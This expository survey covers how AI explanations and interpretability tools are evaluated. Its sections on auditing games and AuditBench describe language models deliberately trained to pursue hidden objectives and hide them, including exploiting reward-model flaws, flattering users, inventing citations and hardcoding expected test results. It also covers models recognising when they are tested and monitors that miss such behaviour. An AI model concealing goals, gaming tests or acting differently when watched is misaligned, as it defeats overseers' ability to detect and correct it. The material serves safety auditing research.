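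In one example, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The observer sees the description, the answer and a second patient who differs in one or two features, and predicts the model's answer for that patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

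$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the observer's accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative score that they made predictions worse.

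The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five smaller or cheaper models as observers. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For all but the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure, the second question in each pair was a real entry from the same dataset. This avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce. Results for some of the models were:

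| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, scores showed no clear trend with size. The researchers compared explanations written for the user with chains of thought only in the Qwen 3 family. The explanations predicted behaviour better, though the chains of thought were about five times as long.

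Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The 6% to 15% range is only a rough measure of deception, because it includes cases in which the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation.

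The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and all the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so an observer would have done better without its explanations.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's behavior without containing anything that only the model knows. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized simulatability gain (NSG). They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

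That advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. In all five families, another family's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain that the models' own did. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could infer from the question and the answer.

The observers' own errors also account for part of the gain. Without an explanation, they too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same. Explanations cut one observer's rate of this error from 39% to 20%. The two strongest observers made fewer such errors, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The NSG therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation, so a tester should report which observers were used.

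Random variation in the models' answers did not explain most of the remaining errors. An observer that knew each model's most frequent answer to every question could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of about 35% for both.

### How both results can be true

Hint tests check whether an explanation mentions one particular influence, while forward simulation checks whether it helps predict the model's answers when ordinary features of the input change. Suppose a model's explanation correctly says that age and chest pain count towards a diagnosis of heart disease, but leaves out a note in the prompt saying that a senior cardiologist suspects the disease. If the note changed the answer, the explanation fails the hint test. It can still do well in forward simulation if the test cases vary the patient's age and chest pain but keep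 the note the same.

The explanations could also have omitted a lot and still produced these simulation results. Even the best explanations removed only about a third of the observers' errors, and the researchers chose tasks in which the models had no clear incentive to hide anything. A tester who worries about a particular influence, such as a patient's ethnicity or a manager's stated preference, should vary it in the test questions. Mayne and colleagues found no sign that changes in race or sex made misleading explanations more common in the income data, but that finding covers one task.

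### Explanations written by agents

A language model can also act as an agent that explains another model. It selects explanation tools such as SHAP, runs them and describes the results in words. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 41 scenarios for such agents, based on the survival game Crafter. They trained three models to play the game, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. Each scenario combines one of these players, a situation in the game and a question, such as why the player makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

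Another language model turns each explanation into five predictions, each about how the player would act after a particular change to the situation. The benchmark makes each change, runs the player and scores the explanation by comparing the player's actions with the predictions.

Agents that passed on their tools' results without checking them scored at most 0.18, although their explanations were almost perfectly fluent. The best existing method, a dashboard that displays the tools' results directly, scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues then had an agent break its draft into claims and test the doubtful ones on the player. For example, if the agent had written that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, it could remove the iron and see whether the player's action changed. This raised the score to 0.46. An agent asked to reconsider its draft without running tests scored 0.18, so rewriting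 alone did not help.

This is good evidence for testing claims before showing them to a user, but the size of the gain is less certain because the agent checked its claims with the same operation that the benchmark used for scoring, and no comparison gave an unchecked agent the same number of extra queries. Simple claims also lead to easier tests, so the explanation that the player sleeps when it is tired may score better than one that describes a long-term plan. Kim and colleagues therefore report a separate score for how informative each explanation is, and warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements.

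They also found that a high score can come from general knowledge. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without access to the model it was explaining scored 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. The agent that tested its claims scored 0.70. When the researchers removed the most important feature from the reoffending data and retrained the model, the score without access fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the accuracy that observers reach without an explanation.

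### Disagreement between metrics

Metrics that measure nearly the same quantity tend to agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* compares three ways of measuring how much an answer changes after an intervention, and finds correlations of at least 0.67 between them. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a detail of the calculation, but it doesn't show that the three metrics measure faithfulness.

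Metrics built on different ideas agree much less. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two such metrics to explanations from four models on six sets of questions. One averages three checks, including whether the model detects that important words are missing from the question. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The two metrics gave conflicting labels to about half the explanations.

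That figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of cutoff. They labelled the top quarter of explanations on the averaged metric as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If the rewriting metric labelled three-quarters as faithful, at least half of the labels would conflict, even if both metrics ranked the explanations in the same order. Comparing the rankings would be more informative.

The choice of metric had practical effects, however. Dhaini and colleagues used the explanations as worked examples in prompts for mathematics problems. Choosing the explanations that scored highest on the averaged metric raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points over random selection, while choosing by the rewriting metric lowered it by 0.3. For Mistral 7B, both choices lowered accuracy, by 5.7 and 40.5 points respectively. These results show that the metrics are not interchangeable, but they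 don't show which is better, because an explanation can be useful as a worked example without being faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that results differed between models. Gemma's chains of thought did relatively well on the test that replaced them with dots and relatively badly on the test that unlearned individual steps, while Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern in most settings. Sun concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. As with removal tests, a tester should therefore choose the metrics in advance and report every score.

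### Predicting behaviour and describing computation

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Claude's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1 is false, but an observer who believed it would still correctly predict the answer to every sum Claude gets right. Forward simulation cannot detect this kind of error, because the stated method and the real one give the same answers.

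For many purposes, an explanation only needs to predict what the model will do. A doctor who wants to know whether a model would change its diagnosis for an older patient doesn't need to know how it represents age. But an engineer who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way in an unfamiliar situation may need to know the method it actually uses, since two methods that give the same answers to every test question can give different answers elsewhere. The scores are also averages, so they cannot guarantee that the explanation of one patient's diagnosis is right.

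Outsiders can run forward simulation and hint tests on a model's final explanations with ordinary queries. Young tested all 12 models through a commercial service, and the Claude judge cost about $49. To test the chain of thought, outsiders also need the provider to show it in full. Corruption tests require a way to insert altered reasoning before the answer. Measuring direct and indirect effects requires the model's probabilities, and unlearning individual steps requires its weights. Even with the weights, these tests show only which changes to the reasoning affect the answer. To check whether an explanation describes the computation, researchers must examine the model's internals with tools that also need validation.

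## Testing interpretability tools on models with known hidden properties

Researchers use interpretability tools to study how a network works by examining its internal activity. To check a tool, they can build a model with a known property and see whether the tool, or a team using it, finds that property. Tests that use artificial lesions in brain scans follow the same principle, but they put the known answer in the data instead of the model.

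Researchers can choose an algorithm and set a network's weights, by hand or with a compiler, to carry it out. *XAI-Units* uses networks built this way to test feature attributions. The researchers know every step of such a network, but it is far smaller and tidier than a trained language model. They can also train a language model until it has a particular habit or goal. They then know what the model does and which training caused it, but not which weights produce it.

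Many of the tools under test are sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can name, or forms of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activity in one part of the network with activity recorded from another input, and checks whether the output changes. Anthropic did this when it replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. If the output doesn't change, the patched part may still matter, because another part may do the same job.

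### An auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a version of Claude and had four teams investigate the model without knowing its objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reused the model, describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences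 and to conceal this. An auditor who notices chocolate in odd recipes has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor must discover that the model is exploiting what it has learned about flaws in reward models.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Two could use both sparse autoencoders and the training data. The third had no autoencoder, but could search the training data and sample from the model without the usual restrictions. It found the objective by writing the start of a private note in the model's name and letting the model continue. The fourth team, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed.

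One team worked at each of the lower levels of access, so the result could partly reflect the teams' skill or luck. But later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents, which would not help an auditor whose autoencoder was not trained on them.

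### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that a human team cannot repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer. They therefore built a larger set of test models for an AI auditor, which starts each game without any memory of earlier ones. They chose 14 hidden behaviours for the models, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

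The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in two ways. One used conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and the other used 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder version of this training used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while a harsher version also penalised answers that did. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

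The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
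| Text completion with a helper model: the model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with a helper model: the model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model: the auditor writes the first words of the model's response | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
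| Honesty steering, which shifts internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The difference came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the responses. Without the helper model, the auditor did not use text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

Tools that inspect or change the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but after the harsher concealment they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a clear difference in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose output pointed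 it towards questions about AI policy. It found the scepticism in 15 with text completion using the helper model.

An auditor can also fail to make good use of the right evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found activity related to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an auditor does with it the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, a good score for a tool on its own does not show that the tool improves audits.

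The success rates are also generous, since an auditor can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed if the tenth is right. All 56 models had a hidden property. Like a probe tested without a random network for comparison, an auditor tested only on such models has no measured false alarm rate, which a supervisor would need before acting on an accusation.

### Scoring circuits and internal variables

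Auditing games test whether someone can discover an unknown property. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests how precisely a method can locate a mechanism when the researcher already knows what to look for. It has two tracks and covers four tasks and five models.

The first track is about circuits, the components and connections that carry out a particular task. Nobody can simply look up the right circuit in most trained models, so the benchmark measures how well the proposed circuit works on its own. Faithfulness in this setting usually means

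$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disrupted. Suppose the whole model scores 4 and the fully disrupted one scores 0. If a circuit with 5% of the connections scores 3, its faithfulness is 0.75. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. A method therefore does well if it finds small circuits that do most of the work.

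This is an insertion test on the model's internals, so a circuit that leaves out a redundant component can still get full marks.

The second track concerns causal variables, such as the state in the question about Dallas and its state capital. A method must find how to read that variable from the model's activity. The tester then changes the variable within that activity, for example from Texas to California, and checks whether the output changes as expected, from Austin to Sacramento.

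In tests by Mueller and colleagues, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates how much each component affects the output, and mask optimisation, which learns which components the model can do without. The best method for finding causal variables was distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced to find a match between an algorithm and a network. The parts that sparse autoencoders identified were no better for this purpose than the model's own neurons.

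Sparse autoencoders did poorly here, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Researchers train distributed alignment search on examples of the variable it has to find, but they train sparse autoencoders without specifying a variable. An auditor looking for an unknown objective cannot supply the examples that distributed alignment search needs.

Teams in the 2025 shared task improved on these results. In the circuit track, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. In the variable track, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial gains from non-linear methods. Those gains need a further check, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that a sufficiently flexible match can succeed even on a network with random weights.

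### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. Such a tool's answers can be based on the question rather than the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar tools, rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by up to ten percentage points.

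Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed, need no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The two copies train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

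where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The two copies train together, so they could develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

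An NLA's statements about the input are easy to check against the input, and many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training while reconstruction improved, so the training score does not measure truthfulness. Statements about the model's reasoning have no text to check them against, and they may be false at a different rate.

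To test such statements, the researchers intervened on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA's text at the end of the first line indicated that it would end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, but the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely in general. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made the model give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the text described something the model was using, because the edit did not specify odd numbers as the answer.

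The same study examined whether models recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers varied conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. The NLA texts mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and generally less often when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. The texts also changed as expected when the researchers shifted the model's activity towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

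These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not show how often the model actually recognised that it was being tested. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the NLA detected this recognition less often than it appeared openly in the model's responses, probably because the researchers read the model's activity at only 50 words or word parts in each long response.

### Back to the auditing game

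Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested an AI auditor on the model with the invented Oxford study. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, the auditor found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is an improvement where earlier tools had failed, though the auditor with the NLA still missed the objective in at least 85% of its attempts.

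The NLA may have drawn its mention of the study from its own weights rather than from the activation. It started as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford documents. But an NLA trained on a later layer did not produce terms for reward-model bias, in line with earlier work that had found such activity only near the middle of the network. That suggests the activation played some part. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know the model's hidden property, but it matters to someone who wants to know what influenced a particular answer.

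The researchers also added a clause to the rules for judging a win, because the earlier rules gave too little credit to auditors who proved their case from the model's internals instead of its training data. The change is reasonable, but it favours the researchers' own tool, and an independent judge would have made the result more convincing.

Auditors who could search only the pretraining documents did better than those who could also search the data from later training, because the second group mostly looked for the cause in the later data, which did not contain the Oxford documents. An NLA did not help auditors who searched only the pretraining documents.

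### Use in production

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine new models before release. It recommends reading their output for themes and confirming any finding with another method. In May 2026 it thought they required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since an NLA writes hundreds of words or word parts for each activation it reads.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that by December the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. He adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can still be useful if it only selects cases for people to investigate by other means, but a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

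Lindsey's practical reason for using the tools before they are fully reliable is that tests of stated reasons will miss more as models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

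A planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training on a narrow subject leaves a small, readable trace in a model's activity. A fault that developed gradually from many kinds of training data might leave no such trace.

The success rates in *AuditBench* support this concern. Averaged across tools, the auditor found 51.3% of the behaviours planted by training on documents and mildly concealed, but only 22.2% of those planted by training on conversations and concealed by the harsher method. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, probably because it prompted them to reproduce something like those documents. A tool can therefore score well by recovering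 training text, which wouldn't help to find a fault that no document described.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best represents the faults of future models. This is sensible, but it only adds more kinds of artificial cases. As with other easy tests that have known answers, a tool's failure on planted behaviours is more informative than its success.

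Faults that nobody planted provide a different kind of evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. One such message mentioned vodka, but NLA texts referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

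The NLA had helped to find a natural fault, and the training data independently confirmed the cause. But this is a selected success. To estimate how often the tools find natural faults, Anthropic would also have to report the investigations in which they did not help. Even then, the estimate could not account for faults that no method has found.

### Who runs the tests

Most of this work comes from the laboratories whose models are at issue. Anthropic researchers ran the original auditing game and the NLA study. They also worked on *AuditBench* with researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the University of Freiburg and MATS, a research training programme. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another test, from January 2026, in which the company checked whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage it openly. Keeping the searchers ignorant of the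 planted property removes one source of bias, but a laboratory can still choose properties that its tools are good at finding.

Outsiders can repeat some of the work, because Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and auditor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several open models. Closed commercial models are harder to test, even with "black-box" tools. The best tools in *AuditBench* do not read the model's internals, but they must be able to write the beginning of the model's response, make it write the user's part, or bypass the chat format. Many commercial services do not offer these options. In the original game, the team with ordinary customer access failed because it could only ask questions, and an outside auditor might fail for the same reason.

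### What an outside reviewer could judge

A laboratory can also let an outside organisation review its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Misalignment means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's own assessment, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

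METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, published a review of this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions and compare it with the public version, but they could not test the models or check the measurements.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring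 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a review based on a single document can therefore correct an impression left by the public version.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, readers might not learn of a review that the company had blocked.

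Other METR reviews had better access. In March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In November it published an assessment, based on extensive private data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as of October. That work also led METR to question one of the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

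METR's better access as a reviewer did not give the public better evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, citing the need to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the removal and describe the missing material in general terms. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves.

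## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be useless to the nurse or loan officer who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they understand or decide, but they don't agree on what to measure. In March and April 2025, 20 specialists in AI and human-computer interaction met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes what the group produced.

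One participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanation systems. Some of the terms are synonyms and others overlap. Even "understanding" is ambiguous, because a person may understand an explanation without understanding the model. A nurse can see that blood pressure has the longest bar in a chart and still not know what the model would do if the pressure were lower. Another participant, Nava Tintarev, pointed out that researchers have replicated few studies of explanations, so it is often unclear how much a result depends on the task or the comparison group.

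### The seminar's criteria

The participants defined a shorter list of criteria and suggested ways to measure them:

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | How well people think they understand the system | Questionnaire |
| Actual understanding | How accurate their understanding is | Questions about the system, or predictions of its outputs |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | How accurately the explanation reflects the model's decision-making | Change a factor that the explanation names and see whether the output changes |
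| Stability | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | Compare the explanations of similar cases |
| Self-reported trust | How much people say they trust the system | Questionnaire or bets |
| Reliance | Whether people follow the system's advice when they should | Compare their decisions before and after the advice |
| Team performance | How good the joint decisions of person and system are | The usual measure for the task, such as accuracy |

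Measuring both actual and perceived understanding shows whether people are overconfident. Trust and reliance also need separate measurements, since a nurse in a hurry may follow a system she doesn't trust.

How much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. For an audit, the participants considered actual understanding, fidelity and stability important, but reliance and team performance irrelevant. For a system that advises nurses, reliance and team performance matter most.

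In every case, the participants wanted researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. This order makes sense because user studies are slow and expensive, and a good result for a false explanation might only show that it is persuasive.

### One free bed

The seminar's most complete case study concerns a nurse who has one free intensive-care bed and must choose a patient for it. An AI system ranks the patients by urgency, and the researchers want to know whether explaining the ranking helps. The experiment would go like this:

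1. The researchers recruit nurses, because the explanations require medical knowledge, and take patient cases from medical training material.
2. They divide the nurses into three groups. One sees only the ranking. Another also sees a counterfactual that would have put patient B above patient A. The third sees the ranking with a feature attribution for placing A above B.
3. Each nurse reads about ten patients and chooses one without help.
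4. The nurse then sees the ranking, with any explanation, and makes a final choice.
5. The nurse repeats this for further sets of patients. The system is right 80% of the time, because the participants feared that a less accurate one would put the nurses off.
6. In an optional test of understanding, the nurses see new cases with explanations but no rankings, and predict the rankings.
7. A questionnaire asks about trust, perceived understanding, helpfulness and satisfaction.

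The researchers then count how often the nurses chose the right patient. Nurses rely on the system too little when they reject correct advice and too much when they accept wrong advice. Comparing a nurse's unaided first choice with the final one shows whether the advice changed the nurse's mind.

The plan also calls for separate results for right and wrong recommendations, because overall accuracy can rise even when people stop catching the system's errors. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and nurses without explanations choose the right patient 85% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. If explanations persuade them to accept every recommendation, their overall accuracy rises to 80%, but their accuracy when the system is wrong falls from 40% to zero.

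The plan doesn't specify how many nurses and cases the study needs. It also omits the fidelity and stability checks that the participants wanted done first.

### How often researchers involve people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count the studies that test explanations on people in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large publication database, for terms such as "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers from about a decade. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included a test of their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of all the papers. A news article from the laboratory gives the number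 as 126, which is also 0.7%.

The true share is probably higher, because the search missed abstracts that mention only a "user study" or "participants", as well as papers that describe their study only in the main text, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found user studies in about 11% of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A share of 10 to 20% is more plausible for papers at leading conferences, which is still low for a field meant to make AI understandable to people.

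Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several used only two or three experts. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much people's understanding declines when an explanation becomes less correct. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through an online service and showed them jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into classes A and B. Every curve in class A contained a particular peak and every curve in class B a particular valley, both hard to spot among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map highlighted the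 part of the curve that determined the class, but did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

The researchers assigned the classes themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the right explanation and could control how far each heat map departed from it. One group saw heat maps that highlighted the whole peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Each participant practised on 20 curves, learning the supposed AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. This is forward simulation with human observers.

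| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 85% or 100%. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points.

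Participants varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. So lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

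Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Of the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the 55% group and 59% of the group with fully correct heat maps. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in that last group, and even then by at most 0.43. A satisfaction questionnaire therefore cannot replace a test of understanding.

The study has no comparison group that worked without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst heat maps were useless or drew attention away from the right place. It also covers only one kind of error and one simple rule, on curves that meant nothing to the participants. A cardiologist reading a heart trace might notice a misplaced highlight and ignore it.

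### Automatic scores in place of people

Developers usually compare explanation methods by automatic scores, such as those from removal tests, and assume that a higher score means a more helpful explanation. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, raising the correctness of explanations from 55% to 70% would have greatly improved a benchmark score but did not noticeably help anyone, while raising it from 70% to 85% did help. Even when the explanations were perfectly correct, 28 of 51 people gave fewer than 16 right answers.

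Nobody knows where SHAP or LIME would fall on this scale, because a removal test doesn't measure the overlap that Baer and colleagues controlled. A tester can therefore use an automatic score to reject a bad explanation, but not to conclude that a good one will help readers.

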